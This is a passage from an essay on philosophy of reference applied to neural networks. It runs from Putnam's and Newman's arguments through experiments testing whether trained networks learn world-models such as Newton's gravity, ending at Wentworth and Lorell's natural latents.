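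Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument assumes only that the theory is consistent, not that it is ideal, so any consistent theory would be true unless it was wrong about how many things there are. Lewis also notes that the argument is compatible with most of the realist's picture. There is still a world with many parts, and a theory is still true or false under a given assignment, but too many assignments make it true.

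The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents Putnam's argument as a dilemma. Realists must hold either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam considered both options absurd. A correspondence theorist won't find the first absurd, since they already think physicists could be wrong about the photon beyond the horizon without ever finding out. But they still have to explain why "goblin" doesn't mean a clock.

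### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made much the same point in 1928, as Lewis acknowledges. Bertrand Russell had proposed that people know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. On this view, they know that its parts stand in some relation that forms a certain pattern, but not what the parts or the relation are like.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) says that two systems have the same structure if someone can pair their members one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

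Suppose that four people form a ring, in which each knows two of the others. A spoon, a coin, the Moon and Lisbon have the same structure if we call two of them "linked" when they are next to each other in that list, or when they are the spoon and Lisbon. We can define such a relation for any pattern and any collection of the right size, so the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure implies nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

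One response is that "linked" isn't a real relation, only a list of pairs. Newman replied that real relations are easy to find once things have names. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, with a joined to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins the same pairs, and it is more than a list. Russell's defenders would then have to say that the world's structure comes from an important relation, not a trivial one. But nobody can compare the importance of relations they know nothing else about, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. He concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, such as one event being causally next to another, so Russell could no longer say that people know only structure.

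Newman's objection matters for networks because researchers often argue that a network represents things by showing that distances between its internal states match distances between those things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that these matches are not trivial, because the measure of distance inside the network is fixed in advance. Søgaard also requires that people be able to recognise the relations in a world-model, such as distance in space or time. The reply seems right as long as researchers also choose the relation in the world in advance. If they tried different relations until one matched, Newman's objection would apply.

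### What state 1 means

Suppose again that a network predicting the two lamps has an internal quantity that is 1 when they are on and 0 when they are off. The network contains the Switch model if 1 means that a hidden switch is up, and Reversed-switch if 1 means that the switch is down. A researcher can label the quantity either way without changing the network's predictions, so lamp readings alone can't determine which label is right. But if the room really has a switch, and it is up when the lamps are on, then the network is right about the switch if 1 means up and wrong every minute if 1 means down.

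The structural claim that the network represents "something with two states that always matches the lamps" doesn't distinguish Switch from Copy either, as Newman's objection would lead us to expect. A cautious researcher might prefer this claim to either label, but it is true in any room where the lamps agree, even one without a switch, because the lamps' shared state fits the description.

### Natural properties

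Lewis's answer to Putnam starts from an ordinary way of introducing names. A detective says that one person committed certain murders and calls that person "Jack the Ripper". The name then refers to whoever best fits the description. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Putnam's problem arises when people try to introduce every word of a theory this way at once. The words then refer to whatever makes the theory true, and something almost always will. Lewis finds this result incredible and concludes that something else must constrain reference, whether or not anyone can find out what.

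His own suggestion, adapted from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, is that some things are better suited to be referred to than others. Most possible collections of objects are miscellaneous, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, which makes them more eligible as referents. Eligibility comes in degrees. The silver things are a more eligible class than the metal things, which are more eligible than the green things. The correct assignment best balances making people's theories true with giving their words eligible referents.

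According to Lewis, physicists discover the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less eligible because connecting them to physics takes long chains of definitions, though a random collection would take far longer ones. People can still refer to a poor candidate if they have good reason to, as Lewis does with an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

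This is enough to reject the goblin theory, because the set of pairs that made its "controls" claim true was arbitrary. Causal control is a much more natural relation, and the clock doesn't control the lamps. However, natural properties are close to the "important" relations that Newman thought absurd. Lewis's main defence is that physicists claim to discover such properties, and anyone who takes physics at face value should believe them.

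Naturalness doesn't help with state 1, because "up" and "down" are equally natural, and "lamp 1 is on" is about as natural as either. It might even mislead someone judging a network, because networks are often misaligned with the natural variables of the system they model, as Freeborn argues. For example, if an internal number tracks a mixture of air pressure and humidity, a judge who prefers natural referents might decide that it stands for pressure and then count every effect of humidity as an error.

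### Causes

On causal theories, a state refers to whatever produces it in the right way. In the room with a real switch, the switch goes up, the lamps light, a camera registers them, and the network's state becomes 1. Moving the switch down never produces state 1. So if state 1 stands for a position of the switch, it stands for "up", even though a judge who can't open the box won't know this.

If an electrician had wired the switch the other way round, state 1 in an identical network would have stood for "down". The network therefore can't be wrong about which position goes with the lamps, whereas a person can, because their word "up" is already connected to ceilings and skies. Switch and Reversed-switch are rivals when a person asserts them, but they amount to the same model for a network that has only ever received lamp readings. This agrees with Quine's view that they are one theory in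 two notations.

A causal theory must also specify which of a state's causes the state stands for. The switch, the lamps, the light and the camera's signal all help to produce state 1, and Copy and Switch differ over whether one of those causes exists. A causal theory also has difficulty explaining errors. Suppose a passing car's headlights sometimes make the camera register the lamps as on. If a state stands for whatever produces it, then state 1 stands for "lamps or headlights", and the network is never wrong.

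Lewis thinks causal theories often work but descriptions sometimes do better, and he would combine the two. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection applies to every causal theory of perception, including those without Russell's emphasis on structure.

### What a state is for

Teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, makes better sense of errors. On this theory, a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. Freeborn explains that what counts as correct for a state depends on the role that evolution, learning or training selected it for. If training shaped state 1 to track the lamps, the network makes a mistake when headlights trigger that state.

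The theory also explains why a map of London is about London, although London isn't about the map. Each carries information about the other, since someone who knew the city well could predict much of what the map shows. But the mapmaker made the two match by changing only the map.

Teleosemantics allows for very large errors too. Suppose a blindfolded person in Paris believes they are in London and has a detailed picture of the streets around them. The person formed the picture to represent their surroundings, so it is about Paris and almost entirely wrong. If it were about whatever it fitted best, it would be an accurate picture of London.

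One objection is that a mapmaker can aim at accuracy only if they already have thoughts about the city, and then something must explain what those thoughts are about. Defenders reply that optimisation doesn't always need a mind. Evolution shaped eyes without intending anything, and a training procedure adjusts a network automatically. The theory is attractive for AI because developers know exactly what score the training procedure was improving. For the same reason, it raises an awkward question about networks trained only to predict readings.

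### Just more theory?

Putnam had a general answer to replies like these. Suppose a realist says that "A" refers to lamp 1 because lamp 1 causes people to use the name. The shuffle can also reassign the words "causes" and "refers", so the realist's sentence will be true under both assignments and can't rule either out. Putnam compared this to explaining a sign that reads "COW" by holding up another that reads "REFERS" or "CAUSES". In a 1980 paper that Abbott and Hauser quote, he wrote that adding a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". He could object to "natural" and "optimised" in the same way.

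Lewis, like the philosopher Michael Devitt before him, replies that this misunderstands the proposal. The realist requires an assignment to fit the actual causes, rather than to make a sentence about causes true. For example, if spilled wine caused a stain, it did so whatever anyone means by "cause".

Lewis admits that this reply will never end the argument. Each time a realist describes what fixes reference, a sceptic can ask what fixes the reference of the words in the description, and the realist can only repeat the answer. But Lewis thinks the description may still be correct, and its words may refer to definite things because of the relation it describes.

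Lewis concludes that reference depends partly on facts outside people's heads. He also suggests why Putnam's answer is tempting. People tend to assume that their words refer to things because speakers have decided that the words should. If reference depended only on such decisions, any constraint on it would be one more thing that people say or think, and therefore just more theory.

This is a good reply, and it seems even stronger for a trained network than for a language. The lamp network has no theory of reference for Putnam to reinterpret. Light from the lamps had reached the camera, and training had changed the network in response, before anyone asked what state 1 meant. Putnam can still challenge the words a judge uses to describe this, but that challenge applies equally to everything else the judge says, including any doubts about the network.

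### The world or the readings?

Causes or training may connect a state to something outside the network other than what a judge cares about. Developers trained the lamp network only to predict camera readings, so a strict teleosemanticist might say that its states are about readings. When a faulty camera registers light while the lamps are off, state 1 is wrong about the lamps but right about the reading.

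If most texts repeat a popular mistake about history, a language model will usually predict text better by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. The internal state behind that prediction would match what people write but not what happened.

However, a network trained on readings can benefit from tracking what lies behind them. Suppose the lamps are equally likely to be on or off for the next hour and don't change during it, and the camera independently gives a wrong reading 10% of the time. The first three readings are on, on and off. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the lamps are on is

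(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9.

The next reading will be "on" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If someone turns on a second camera that is wrong 20% of the time, its first reading will be "on" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A network can calculate both predictions from one number, 0.9, the probability that the lamps are on. If a researcher found this number inside the network, the simplest interpretation would be that it stands for something about the lamps. A sceptic could still call it a summary of the readings, but would have to explain why it also works for a camera that has not yet produced any.

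The example also shows a limit of this answer. Distinguishing the lamps from the readings helps the network because the two sometimes disagree. If a hidden switch always matches the lamps, distinguishing the switch from the lamps brings no similar benefit, and nothing in the network's training determines which of them the number stands for.

### Six positions on language models

Søgaard identifies five positions on whether language models have semantics and argues for a sixth. The classification separates inferential semantics, or how words relate to other words, from referential semantics, or how words relate to things. For example, a model uses inferential semantics when it works out that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle.

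| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only syntax | No | No |
| 2. Only inference | Yes | No |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles that of the world |
| 4. Communication | Yes | Yes, because text connects the model to people who use the words |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback |
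| 6. Søgaard's view | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and external connections |

Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and others who hold that language models learn only syntax point out that developers train these models merely to fill in missing words. Søgaard replies that the models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must guess many of the words, and that guessing well requires knowing how meanings are related. He suspects that people who say "only syntax" mostly mean that the models lack reference.

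The main evidence against the inference-only position comes from comparisons between models. Researchers have matched the internal word representations of two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. They have also found simple mappings from language models' representations to those of image models and to recordings of brain activity. Søgaard argues that these results would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and inference.

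This is impressive evidence that the models share a structure with other representations, but it doesn't settle whether they refer to the world, because images and brain recordings are themselves representations. Søgaard recognises this and distinguishes weak reference (to some representation of the world) from strong reference (to the world itself), claiming empirical support only for weak reference.

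Søgaard also considers the objection that a language model's function is just to predict the next word. He replies that the match between a model's structure and the world's is not accidental, because training produced the structure and the model uses it to predict. Several studies have found that language models perform better the more closely their structure matches that of other languages' models or of databases of facts. Søgaard adds that "function" is ambiguous, because developers train models to predict text but also select them for their abilities. If developers keep the models that answer questions correctly, then on the teleosemantic account the models' states may be partly for representing the world accurately.

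The chatbots-only position implies that a language model refers to things only after training with human feedback. Søgaard imagines a model so good at conversation that this training changes none of its parameters. The chatbot would then be identical to the original model, yet only the chatbot would refer to anything. If people copied both and shared them online, some copies would understand language and others would not. Søgaard finds this absurd, but a defender of teleosemantics may not, because they already accept that an accidental ink spill identical to a map of London would not be about London.

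Søgaard argues that if we rely only on communication, we attribute understanding too easily. Suppose two models learn from the same text, which includes the sentence "Benny slams the door". One connects "door" with "slams" and the other connects it with "Benny". They have the same external connections, but the first seems to understand more. By the communication standard, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language. Søgaard therefore combines internal structure and communication as sources of reference. Structure may explain how a model's colour words get their meaning, while a proper name depends more on a chain of speakers leading back to its bearer. This seems sensible, though it leaves open what a word means when structure and communication link it to different things.

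### Connecting a whole system to its target

In Freeborn's 2026 account of understanding in deep learning, a system understands a property of its target if it meets four conditions. It must contain an adequate model of the target, and that model must track the property without merely memorising examples. "Bridge principles" must connect the model's terms to the target, and the system must be able to use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

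Bridge principles are stable links between a system and what it models. They include the procedures that turn measurements into inputs and those that turn internal numbers into a forecast. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if developers fix them before the system is in use and the system applies them automatically. So the whole system, including its instruments and displays, is often what understands the weather, rather than the network alone. This condition also excludes assignments like Putnam's, because he chose what each word would stand for afterwards, to make the theory true.

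The lamp network meets the conditions for the lamps if its camera points at them and its display shows whether they will be on. Nothing in this setup connects state 1 to the position of a switch. A researcher who later fits a probe and labels its output "up" may have found information in the network, but the researcher supplied the label. Freeborn treats such probes as evidence about what a model contains, and counts them as part of the system's own ability only if developers build them into it.

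Freeborn leaves open what makes a state about something, and accepts that a causal, teleosemantic or other account might work. Most of the paper's examples come from areas such as geometry and algebra, where it is fairly clear what the inputs stand for. Freeborn thinks people often confuse two questions about language models: whether a model understands human language, and whether this gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. Answering them requires different evidence and bridge principles. For example, a network that had learned a judge's mistakes from the judge's notes could model the judge's writing very well and still be a poor guide to the lamps.

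## Good predictions from different models: experiments on trained networks

Researchers can use planetary orbits to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned what produces its data. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This made accurate predictions possible, but only for orbits. Decades later Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on cannonballs and causes tides. Researchers can simulate orbits from Newton's law, train a network on the positions alone, and look inside it for anything like the law.

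### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They ignored the pull of planets on each other and wrote each system as a sequence of positions, which came to 20 billion tokens in total. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming each planet stays where it is.

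They then fine-tuned the network, training it further with fewer examples on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network received 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system and predicted the rest badly. For a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers ran a computer search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and repeated it on five random samples.

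| Sample | Best formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these makes physical sense, and three of them leave out the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it used a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible. A judge who scored only the predicted positions would not have noticed the problem.

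### How a network generalises

Vafa and colleagues also wanted a test that did not depend on a single quantity such as force, so they looked at the network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others that fit the data equally well. A person who thinks about orbits as Newton did will use masses, positions and velocities to generalise from a few new examples. A network that has learned Newton's model should do the same.

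Speaking to MIT, Vafa compared their simplest case to a frog on a row of five lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A network learns to predict the next call without receiving the frog's position. The researchers then give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls, each paired with the label of the pad where it ends. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on the second pad, so a network that generalises by position should give them the same label.

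Let φ(x) be the pad where sequence x ends, and m(x) the label that the fine-tuned network gives to x. After many random labellings, the researchers compute two scores:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Both scores are necessary because a network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another. Two different pads share a random label half the time, so even an ideal network would get only 1/2 for distinguishing state. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Networks did well with two or three pads and worse with more. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the next call was always legal.

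Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers used a more general version of the test. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets, each containing the values of a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. They then compared how the network generalised with how a predictor given the true state generalised. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

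### Boards and legal moves

The most informative results come from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The networks received only lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no earlier training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board.

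Two boards can have different discs but the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks treated such boards as alike, so they split the score for distinguishing boards in two. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and the four other types of network showed the same pattern. When they trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

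But the networks can't have discarded everything else about the board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, just as the sequences 10 and 01 gave the same odds for the next digit but not for the one after. A transformer processes the whole game again before each prediction, so it can ignore a difference at one move and use it at the next. Further training also revealed more knowledge of the board than the scores suggest. The transformer learned to predict which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch. Across the types of network, better scores went with better results on tasks like this, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

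### Does the test destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network researchers want to examine. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted a single linear probe to its internal activity. On solar systems outside the training range, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to about 0.05. In the deeper layers, fine-tuning had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and kept constants such as mass. This may explain why three of the five formulas above contain only a mass.

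Both results could be right. The probe shows that information about the force is present in the network, while fine-tuning shows what the network relies on when it has to learn something new. Fine-tuning therefore matters to a scientist who wants to adapt the network to a new problem. The probe should get more weight when the question is what the existing world-model contains, although a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses.

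A network's long-run behaviour can similarly fail to match what its internal states represent. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit transformer of similar size to predict positions and also report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, even though the researchers used the reports only during training. In general, however, they found that a better readout of a physical quantity did not automatically lead to better long-run motion. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video generators learn physical laws to varying degrees just from predicting pixels, and that a model can learn a law yet still generate a video that is wrong.

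### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the trouble came from how the original network's data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such imprecision makes it very hard for a network to learn a law that depends on distance.

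Liu's team trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own errors. This improved the predictions, but a precise representation of force appeared only when the researchers also limited how many past positions a network could use. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics. If the positions are Δt apart, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t),

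where r is the planet's position and a is the acceleration that gravity gives it. In the units of the experiment, a planet at distance 1 from the sun has an acceleration of 1 towards it, and Δt is 0.2. Suppose the planet is at (1, 0) on a circular orbit and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the next point on the circle.

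A network that has 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The researchers used linear probes to look for both methods.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's size and shape | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. They say the Keplerian network has lower error because noise affects a curve through many points less than a force calculated from two. A judge who compared the networks only by their predictions would therefore choose the one that represents force less well.

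The researchers describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that has in effect memorised its training data. This seems unfair, because ellipses correctly describe these orbits. Each simulation contained one planet and a fixed sun, and any planet that stays in orbit under those conditions moves on an ellipse. If the network contains the right length for an ellipse's long axis, its description of that orbit is correct. Ptolemy's epicycles were different, since no planet moved on one. The two networks differ in generality and mechanism, but they can both be correct. The force law explains why the planet turns at each moment, and it would still hold if a second planet pulled the first one off its ellipse. Vafa similarly told MIT that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on one task, but that Newton's ideas could be applied to new ones.

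It is less clear whether the Newtonian network shares this advantage. Liu's team only speculate that it would perform better in unfamiliar situations, and every orbit in their data had a sun of the same strength, so the network could not learn how gravity depends on the sun's mass. Larger models of physical systems also have difficulty generalising. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested 5 architectures in 25 regimes and concluded that their ability to generalise was "highly conditional" on factors such as the type of system and how far ahead they had to predict.

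### Do separately trained networks agree?

Liu's two networks differed because the researchers gave them different amounts of context. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) studied networks that differed only in their random starting values. They designed a network that could express many theories of mechanics. For each physical system, it computes a single number S from position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then predicts acceleration by combining 172 expressions built mostly from the derivatives of S.

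They trained 50 of these networks on each of four simple systems: a spring, a pendulum, a planet under gravity and a spring moving at close to the speed of light. The networks gave very different weights to the 172 expressions. In most networks, however, a single pattern accounted for over 80% of the variation in the final layer's activity, and this pattern was strongly correlated across networks. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned the same theory.

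This is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to an appendix to the paper, the shared pattern in these simple systems is mainly the true acceleration, which the researchers trained every network to output. Networks that all predict the acceleration correctly must match on it, even if they differ in other ways.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on increasingly difficult systems, adding one at a time. Some networks that had mastered the spring failed on the pendulum or on gravity, so the extra data eliminated theories that had worked before. They then compared S with two functions that physicists use to describe motion. The Hamiltonian is usually T + V, the sum of a system's kinetic energy T and potential energy V, and the Lagrangian is usually T − V. More than 90% of the networks trained only on the spring or the pendulum had an S that resembled the Hamiltonian.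 As the systems became more complex, S moved towards the Lagrangian in most networks.

The researchers' choice of coordinates explains at least part of this shift to the Lagrangian. The networks received velocities, but Hamilton's equations use momentum, which in the harder systems is not simply proportional to velocity. The paper acknowledges that this prevented a Hamiltonian description from predicting accurately. With different coordinates, more networks might have stayed with the Hamiltonian.

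### Rival theories or two notations?

A judge who finds a Hamiltonian in one network and a Lagrangian in another may have found two equivalent descriptions of the same motion. For a ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the kinetic energy is v²/2 and the potential energy is x²/2. The Hamiltonian H is their sum, and the Lagrangian L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Hamilton's equations set the rate of change of momentum equal to −∂H/∂x, which is −x. Lagrange's equation sets the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equal to ∂L/∂x, which is also −x. Momentum and ∂L/∂v both equal v here, so both equations give the ball an acceleration of −x. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations are equivalent for any number of particles whose forces come from a potential.

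This means the two descriptions make the same predictions, so they are empirically equivalent. According to *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), philosophers often treat empirical equivalence as necessary for two theories to be the same, but only sometimes as sufficient. Switch and Copy show why it may not be enough. Barrett applies a stricter mathematical standard in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*. As Bradley (2025) explains, Barrett shows that Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics are equivalent on one way of characterising their structure, but only for hyperregular models, in which velocities and momenta convert one to one. Bradley argues that the result extends to gauge theories, an important class that Barrett's proof leaves out.

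Others think Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics differ in more than notation. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, argues that they rest on different geometrical structures and that classical systems have the Lagrangian one. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, points to mathematical and metaphysical differences that may be large enough to make them separate theories.

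The dispute probably matters little for these networks. Where velocity and momentum convert into each other, the two descriptions are intertranslatable and would be one theory by Quine's criterion. Neither posits an object that the other lacks. The networks are therefore more like Switch and Reversed-switch than like Switch and Copy, and a judge would have no reason to mark either one wrong.

Even two different Lagrangians can give the same motion. A particle with no force acting on it moves at constant velocity. Lagrange's equation for such a particle requires ∂L/∂v to stay constant. If L is v²/2, then v is constant. If L is v⁴, then 4v³ is constant, so v is too. *Not so Classical Mechanics* points out that some systems have infinitely many inequivalent Lagrangians for the same paths. The paths alone can't determine which of these a network ought to contain.

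### What counts as having a world-model

Researchers reach different verdicts on the same network partly because they define a world-model differently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look inside the network for a homomorphic image of the data's source, that is, a simplified copy that preserves some of its structure. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into data, and f the network's computation up to some internal layer. The network contains a world-model if there is a simple readout g and a simple description φ such that

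g(f(α(w))) = φ(w).

In a network that had learned to predict the text of Amazon reviews, for example, researchers found a single neuron whose activity matched the reviewer's mood. Here w includes the reviewer's state of mind, f is the processing of the review, g reads the neuron's activity, and φ is a human judgement of whether the reviewer was pleased.

Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify, much as Newman found that almost any collection of objects has a given structure. Li and colleagues add three conditions for an interesting world-model. It is learned if no equally simple readout works on the raw data, emergent if none works on the network's output, and causal if it affects what the network does. The mood neuron was causal, because the network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed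 it at 1.

These conditions help in weighing the result about force. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

a(t) ≈ (r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)) / Δt².

The acceleration is therefore close to a simple combination of the two positions that the short-context network receives and the one it has to predict. Li's team consider the input and the output separately, so force may still meet their conditions. But any network that predicts accurately from two positions already has most of what it needs to represent force, so finding force there is less impressive.

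Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, require a network's internal state to match the latent variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) allows rotations and reflections, so a network that had "up" and "down" reversed would still pass. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that exact recovery is rarely the right target, and that researchers should say which differences they will ignore.

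The strictest predictive definition sets no conditions on internal states. Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, call a world-model faithful if it gives the same probabilities as the true world for every possible outcome after every history and action. They construct worlds that have no quantum parts and that no classical model with finite memory can match. A quantum model can reproduce these worlds exactly with a single three-level quantum system, so it is perfectly faithful even though it works nothing like the world it models. Li's team, by contrast, would deny that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it perfectly predicts every position from a lookup table.

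The table compares these definitions with the test that Vafa's team used.

| Source | What the network must do | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Contain a simplified copy of the world that a simple readout can recover | The simplified description, and a list of the readouts that count as simple |
| Vafa and colleagues | Generalise from small datasets according to the world's state | The possible states, and a rule that assigns one to each input |
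| Zhang and colleagues | Contain the latent variables, up to a simple transformation | The latent variables, and the transformations allowed |
| Lumbreras and colleagues | Give the right probabilities after every history and action | The true probabilities |

### Choosing what to compare a network with

Every entry in the last column depends on a reference model that the researcher chooses, and a different choice can change the verdict. Someone who tested Liu's long-context network only for force would conclude that it had partly learned the right model, and would miss that it represented the ellipses almost perfectly. Someone who tested only for ellipses, as Kepler would have, would pass that network and mark down the one that represented Newton's force. A low score shows that a network lacks the model the researcher had in mind, but the network may have another that is just as accurate.

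A high score can also mislead. If a hidden switch controls the two lamps, a researcher who used Switch as the reference would conclude that even a network that works like Copy represents the switch, because lamp 1 always matches the switch.

With simulated orbits, the reference model is the program that produced the data, so the researcher is comparing the network with something that exists independently of both of them, as a correspondence theorist would want. For ordinary text or a poorly understood disease, the researcher has to use the best available theory instead, and a network that had found a better theory would score lower for differing from it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that definitions based on recovering the true structure also assume that the true model is among those the researcher is considering. Researchers working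 with real data can rarely be sure that it is.

Some checks require the judge to know less. Vafa's five formulas contradict each other, and a judge who had never heard of Newton could see that a network with a single law of gravity would not produce them. The judge would still have to think of asking about force, masses and distance, and a network could pass this check by being consistently wrong.

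Vafa and colleagues accept that having to specify a world-model in advance is a limitation. They could test another candidate, the grouping of Othello boards by legal moves, only because they had thought of it. They would like future methods to construct a network's implicit model automatically from its behaviour. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest a second system that would search a network's activity for simple relationships without human guidance. Such a search would still need some criterion for simplicity. The search that produced the five formulas allowed only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it preferred short formulas, so it could easily have missed a law that was simple in other terms.

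## When models that predict alike share concepts

If all models that predicted equally well had to contain the same concepts, researchers would not have to guess which model to look for inside a network, and they could translate the network's concepts into their own. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks whether such models must share concepts, or whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that we can't express in our own. As a first answer, Levine cites a theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell that gives conditions guaranteeing a translation.

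### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever latent Bob uses, its value will determine the value of hers. The theorem relies on two conditions:

- Mediation: the observables are independent given the latent. Once someone knows the latent, X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂.
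- Redundancy: each observable on its own determines the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. We can estimate the temperature from any small portion of the gas, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about a distant portion.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, meaning each latent fully explains why the observables are related. Under this assumption, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

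To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice can work out hers from X₁ as f₁(X₁) or from X₂ as f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so given its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But independent quantities that vary can't always agree. If each were 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, they would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* is 0 or 1. So the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

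For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's guarantee then requires X₁ to determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too, and redundancy therefore holds.

If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are effectively the same variable. If only Alice's is natural, Bob's may contain detail that hers leaves out.

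### A coin with an unknown bias

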